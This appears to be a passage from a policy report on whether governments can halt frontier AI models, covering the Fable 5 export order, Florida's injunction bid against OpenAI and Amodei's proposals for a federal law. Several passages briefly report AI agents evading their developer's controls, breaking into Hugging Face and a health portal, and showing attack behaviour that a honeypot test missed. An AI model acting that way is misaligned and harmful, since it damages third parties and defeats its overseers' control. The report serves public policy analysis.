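At the federal level, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. InfoCom reports that Amodei welcomed it but argued that the public is at risk if even one company backs out of its voluntary commitments.

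| Rule | Status | Does it reach a prototype? | Can an authority order a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce it since August 2026 | Partly, if the model is headed for the European market | It can block or end sales; power over training is doubtful |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Yes, including decisions to continue development | No; the developer decides |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes, through reports on internal use | No |
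| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Mainly through safety plans and incident reports | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary, September 2026 | Depends on each company's controls | No |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Yes, from before training began | A court could have, at the attorney general's request |

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government has forced a developer to withdraw frontier models once, using a law unrelated to AI safety. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the government ordered it to suspend all access by foreign nationals to that model and the related Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company reportedly could not reliably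 check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

The order came from the Commerce Department, which used its authority over exports that affect national security. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the source at the time. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, later referred to the letter publicly when he withdrew it. American rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", so an export order could apply to a foreign programmer in San Francisco. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of export-control powers of this kind.

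Officials worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Amazon had reportedly given the administration a report on one that gave access to the abilities of Mythos 5, and the White House feared that China could use it, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). Officials first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release voluntarily, and Anthropic says they never told it why. The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution* reports that the company then studied the technique and found that it consisted of asking the model to read code and point out flaws. Other public models could do this too, and people who defend computer systems do it routinely. Anthropic objected that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify recalling a model with so many users.

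The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, and the Office of the National Cyber Director joined talks the following Monday, which ended without agreement. On 30 June, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that the company no longer needed a licence to give foreigners access. The controls had lasted 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

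Lutnick's formal reason for lifting the export restrictions was a new assessment of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach people who shouldn't have them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He also said officials had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Fable 5 came back with additional guardrails and that Anthropic sent some cybersecurity questions to its older model, Opus 4.8. These changes probably helped end the order, but the government has not published its assessment, so outsiders can't tell whether the danger had fallen or officials had decided it was smaller than they first thought.

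The case shows that a government can take a frontier model off the market within hours, but it is weaker evidence that a government can stop a prototype. In principle, an export order could cover an unreleased model, since a foreign researcher who uses one may be receiving controlled technology. Such an order would disrupt any laboratory that employs many foreigners, but American staff could go on training the model. Even if Anthropic had managed to check users' nationality, the order would not have stopped an American criminal from misusing Fable 5. Export law covers who may use a technology, so the order restricted access to the models without addressing whether they were safe.

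The government can also get a developer to restrict a release without a formal order. It asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW. Such requests are quick and flexible, but they give outsiders even less to examine than an order does.

### Florida's attempt at an injunction

On 28 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court in Highlands County to stop OpenAI from developing any new AI model without independent safeguards and approval. His request went well beyond the Commerce order because it would restrict development itself.

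The request was part of a lawsuit Uthmeier had filed in June, mainly about harm to ChatGPT's users. He alleged deceptive trade practices, negligence, failure to warn of risks and public nuisance, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development*. Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* that a federal judge had recently returned the case to state court. The new motion added the Hugging Face attack and other security incidents. It also asked for limits on how ChatGPT treats children and how OpenAI advertises it.

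Uthmeier argued that OpenAI had practically asked for the order, because Altman had called for the industry to slow down. His office wrote that the company's leaders had asked the government to "tie them to the mast", as quoted in WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). The argument is weak, because a company can consistently oppose an order that binds only itself while wanting a rule that also binds its rivals. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models and that policies should apply to the whole industry.

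The judge had not yet ruled when FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* reported the filing. A Wall Street Journal article from late October, carried as Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, describes the request but mentions no ruling, and none seems to have followed by the end of November. OpenAI had offered a pause in training as its answer, but it resumed training on 1 October, three days after Uthmeier filed. The public, and perhaps the court, learned only later that the pause had ended.

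An injunction would also have been hard to apply. The judge would have had to decide who counted as independent, what they had to approve, and whether a routine update was a new model. Uthmeier would have needed OpenAI's records to check whether the company was obeying.

California also sued OpenAI in November, claiming that its testing of dangerous models is a public nuisance. The state asked a judge to order changes and make the company give up the profits from that testing, the Associated Press reports. A few days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, asking for further AI development to be suspended, according to Sostav, a Russian trade publication. Courts can compel documents and testimony, so these cases may reveal a good deal about past prototypes even if no judge orders a halt.

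### Amodei's proposals for a federal law

Anthropic has been asking for a law that would let the government block dangerous models, and its proposals changed considerably during 2026. In June, its CEO, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A government agency could then block or withdraw models that failed. According to The Decoder, his example was the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft designs before they fly.

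In October, Anthropic confirmed that it had shown members of Congress a draft bill. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a blog summary of Politico's reporting, adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

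That threshold is very high for a prototype. In the Hugging Face attack, models evaded their developer's controls and carried out a cyberattack, but nothing suggests that it threatened 50 lives or $1 billion in damage. So the draft would probably not have let the government stop the model afterwards, even though OpenAI thought the incident serious enough to stop much of its work.

Amodei's essay of 30 November sets out five principles that cover more of the development process. Developers would assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as releasing it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests, and embedded evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve its successors. The government could block the training or deployment of a model whose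 capabilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

This last principle would fill the gap in existing laws, but Amodei offers only an outline. The law's strength would depend on who set the limits and how they measured safeguards. The waiting period is simpler to enforce, because a regulator can check a date without interpreting a test score. The regulator would still need the developer's records to see what the model had been doing. Anthropic's own trial of a waiting period lasts 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants in law.

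The October draft would have overridden some state AI laws, but in the November outline Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. InfoCom reports that companies would remain liable for harm they caused even if they followed the new rules. A developer that met every requirement would therefore still have a reason to stop when it saw a danger the rules had missed.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Their prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, but the White House could still resist a bill, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Some critics think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too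 powerful for people to control. Amodei considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

### Should outsiders be able to order a stop?

The main argument for giving outsiders power to stop a model is that it can harm people outside the company developing it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian health portal, the victims had no say in whether the tests should run. A company that decides alone will tend to give too little weight to harm that falls on others. It can also change its promises, as Anthropic did in February with its pledge to pause. An order that applies to every developer also puts each at less of a disadvantage than a voluntary halt would, because its rivals have to stop too.

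Many people who accept this still doubt that governments know enough to use the power well. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes this point about OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation, which relies on a strengthened CAISI to evaluate frontier models. The institute argues that many of the duties in the blueprint can't work until others are in place. For example, a power to block unsafe models is of little use until someone can test them. This is a good reason to fund the testing body first, but a weaker reason to give up on outside power, since the UK's AI Security Institute found attack behaviour in Astra that OpenAI's honeypot test did not reveal.

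Officials could also misuse such a power for political ends, and the Fable 5 order shows how easily. Commerce gave Anthropic no detailed reasons in its letter, published no evidence, and ended the order after private negotiations. An administration could use the same method against a company it disliked, or spare one it favoured. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law, as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Such limits would benefit Anthropic, but they would also protect its competitors and the public. At a minimum, the agency should have to give written reasons that a court can review.

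Some secrecy is unavoidable. A regulator can't publish a working jailbreak or the details of a company's defences, and developers won't share much if their rivals can read it. But a regulator could confirm that a halt had begun, what it covered and whether it was still in force without revealing that information. California already keeps developers' risk summaries and incident reports out of its public records, so officials there may know about a dangerous prototype while the public does not.

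Outsiders are also slow to act. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted a few days, and if an evaluator took the full 72 hours to report a similar attack, the report might come after the attack had ended. Only the developer's monitors and staff can stop a run within an hour. An agency, like a monitoring committee in a drug trial, is better suited to deciding whether a halted run may restart.

Delay can also harm a developer that has done nothing wrong. If officials were mistaken about Fable 5, its customers lost the model for more than two weeks because of an ability that other models already had. A law could limit this damage by letting an agency order a short halt on modest evidence and requiring stronger evidence to extend it. Under a 14-day limit, Commerce would have needed that stronger evidence by 26 June, four days before it withdrew the controls.
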